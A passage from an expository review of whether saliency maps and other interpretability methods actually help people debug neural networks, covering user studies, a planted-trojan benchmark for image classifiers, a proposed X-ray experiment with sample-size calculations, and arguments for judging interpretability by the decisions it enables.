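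| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No difference from the group without maps was significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The closest was the drop to 48.9% with SmoothGrad.

Each group had only five to seven people, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The published confidence intervals are consistent with the oracle maps changing accuracy in choosing a network by anywhere from −5 to +21 points. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the intervals match a calculation that treats every answer as independent, even though each person gave 12 or 15 answers.

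Im and colleagues also report that explanations helped people describe the networks more accurately, but only the oracle maps did so, and only when people were choosing a network. Five of the 12 people with oracle maps mentioned that one network responded to cars, compared with one of six without maps and three of 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. In the blurring task, maps may have distracted people from a simple pattern. Five of the six people without maps noticed that a negative answer stayed negative after blurring, compared with four of 12 with oracle maps and three of 24 with the other maps.

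The researchers drew the oracle maps by rule from the networks' answers and the objects in the image, so the maps were not faithful explanations, and their failure to help does not show that a faithful map would also fail. The result does suggest that a map can contain the answer without its readers finding it. Participants had to work out the rule themselves, and one decided that a network was looking for "long horizontal smears". Readers of a faithful map have a similar problem, because they must work out what the highlighted regions have in common. The experiment with fake hotel reviews gives better evidence that a faithful explanation may not help, since people who had studied a linear model's exact word weights were hardly any better at predicting its answers.

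Professionals can also read too much into an explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use two tools and surveyed 197. One tool was SHAP. The other, from the InterpretML package, builds and plots generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. According to a summary by Jude (2020), the data scientists tended to over-trust the tools. Unfaithful explanations can't be the whole reason, because the plotted curves show exactly how an additive model computes its predictions.

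### Planted faults as a benchmark

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. Each trojan is a fault that links a trigger to a wrong label. A smiley sticker makes the classifier label the image "bullfrog", and a fork anywhere in the picture makes "cicada" more likely. Because the researchers know every trigger, they can count how often a tool reveals it.

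Researchers ran 16 saliency methods on images containing a trigger sticker and measured how well each map matched the sticker's position. Most of the methods did little better than an edge detector, if at all, even though the researchers supplied images with the trigger, which a developer looking for an unknown fault would probably not have. No people took part in the comparison.

Casper and colleagues also tested feature synthesis, which generates an image designed to produce a particular output, so it doesn't need a picture of the trigger. They divided 1,000 people into ten groups. Nine groups each saw images from a different tool, and the tenth saw images from all nine. Everyone tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People shown images from the best tools did clearly better than this but averaged below 50%, and no tool worked for triggers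 that change the style of the whole image.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. Multiple choice makes the task easier still, since the list shows people answers they would never have thought of, such as a fork. Casper and colleagues are also unsure how much a failure on 12 planted faults should count against a tool.

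### Designing a test of usefulness

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, recommend treating explanation methods like medical diagnostics. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone, but it doesn't give a doctor a general understanding of the patient. Researchers would first agree on a narrow use with the people who have the problem, such as finding out whether a network relies on the player to detect a tennis racket. They would then check that simpler tools are not enough, choose some explanation methods, and test faithfulness and usefulness separately. Before recruiting study participants, they could train networks with and without this reliance on the player and check whether a program can distinguish them by how strongly the maps highlight the player.

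In an experiment on SmoothGrad and hospital tags, researchers could train ten networks to estimate a child's stage of development from hand X-rays. For five of the networks, the tag would appear on only one class of training images. For the other five, it would appear equally often on every class, so it wouldn't help predict the class. The researchers would then add the tag to new images to confirm that only the first five networks rely on it.

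Each participant builds or deploys such networks. They examine one network and decide whether to release it, and if they reject it, they must say what is wrong. Half of each group gets a faulty network, so rejecting every network would be right only half the time.

All four groups of participants see the same X-rays and the network's predictions. The first group sees nothing else, the second also sees SmoothGrad maps, and the third sees edge drawings instead of maps, as a further control. The fourth sees a list of the network's most confident mistakes, as a simple alternative to maps. If some test images from other classes carry the tag, a faulty network will misclassify them, and they will fill the list. If the list works as well as the maps, there is little reason to use maps for this purpose.

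The number of people needed per group is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct decisions in the two groups being compared. For a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. If 50% decide correctly without maps and 70% with them, n is 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90. Comparing the maps with three other groups calls for a stricter threshold, which raises n to about 120, or 480 people in all. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take more than 500 people per group.

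The study would need fewer people if each person judged several networks. If one person's judgements have a correlation of 0.2, four of them give as much information as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 2.5 independent judgements, so 48 people per group would be enough if each judged four networks. But each network would then need a different fault, because someone who had found a tag in one network would look for tags in the others.

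The experiment could also measure repair. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes having users suggest improvements and comparing the model's test performance before and after the researchers make them. In this experiment, the researchers could cover up whatever a participant had blamed, retrain the network and test it on X-rays without tags. A participant who had rejected the network for the wrong reason would get no credit.

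Finding suitable participants would be harder than paying them. At the $20 an hour that Im and colleagues paid, half an hour from 480 people would cost $4,800. But only 51 of the 200 participants in the 2022 study described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners. Laypeople are easier to recruit, but they may trust the maps more than experts do, or miss a tag that a radiologist would notice at once.

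Even a clear result would apply only to a narrow task. A tag is small and has sharp edges, which suits a saliency map, so success with tags would not show that the maps reveal a blurred background. Participants who know that some networks are faulty will also search harder than people do in everyday work. Repeating the experiment with other faults and methods would make the results more general and show whether masking or randomization scores predict which methods help.

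### Judging interpretability by the decisions it enables

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to apply a similar standard to interpretability as a whole. They call work actionable if its findings lead to decisions outside interpretability research that people would not otherwise have made. They ask how precisely researchers specify an action and how well they have tested whether it helps. The team includes Wallace and Wiegreffe, who were on opposite sides of the dispute over attention.

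Researchers following the checklist name a problem and an audience, propose an action, try it in realistic conditions, and compare it with ordinary alternatives. When an explanation is meant for users, the most direct measure is whether they do their task better. The definition effectively requires a group without explanations, since otherwise researchers can't know what people would have decided without them. Testing whether the action helps is just as important, because a misleading map can also inform a decision, such as a company's decision to reject a sound network.

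Orgad and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 that meet or apply such a standard. AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, compared ways of steering language models and found that prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods. Agia and colleagues used influence functions to discard harmful training demonstrations for robots, and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero that could be taught to grandmasters. Neither of these last two results depended on saliency maps. Orgad and colleagues also cite Spillner and colleagues as evidence that explanations aimed at users do not reliably improve performance.

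Orgad and colleagues discuss an objection, which they attribute to Bau (2025), that nobody can predict which discoveries will be useful, so researchers should follow their curiosity. They agree that exploratory work is necessary and ask only that the field track what comes of it. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how long a line of research may go without practical results before that counts against it. Saliency methods are a good test case, since people have recommended them for debugging for over a decade.

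Others argue that safety is the only goal that matters, and that using interpretability to make models more capable could do harm. Orgad and colleagues prefer a standard that covers both safety and performance. They answer the objection that interpretability may never beat simpler tools by saying that it already has in some cases, but they concede that the evidence is missing for many lines of research.

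Orgad and colleagues also regard a successful application as evidence that a finding reflects how the model works, although a useful explanation need not be faithful. Their view is convincing if the success depended on the finding, as when covering the tag and retraining fixes the network, but less so if an edge drawing would have led to the same decision. Their criteria for work that modifies models include faithfulness, but their criteria for explanations aimed at users are better performance, understandability and consistency, which would not be enough for an auditor.
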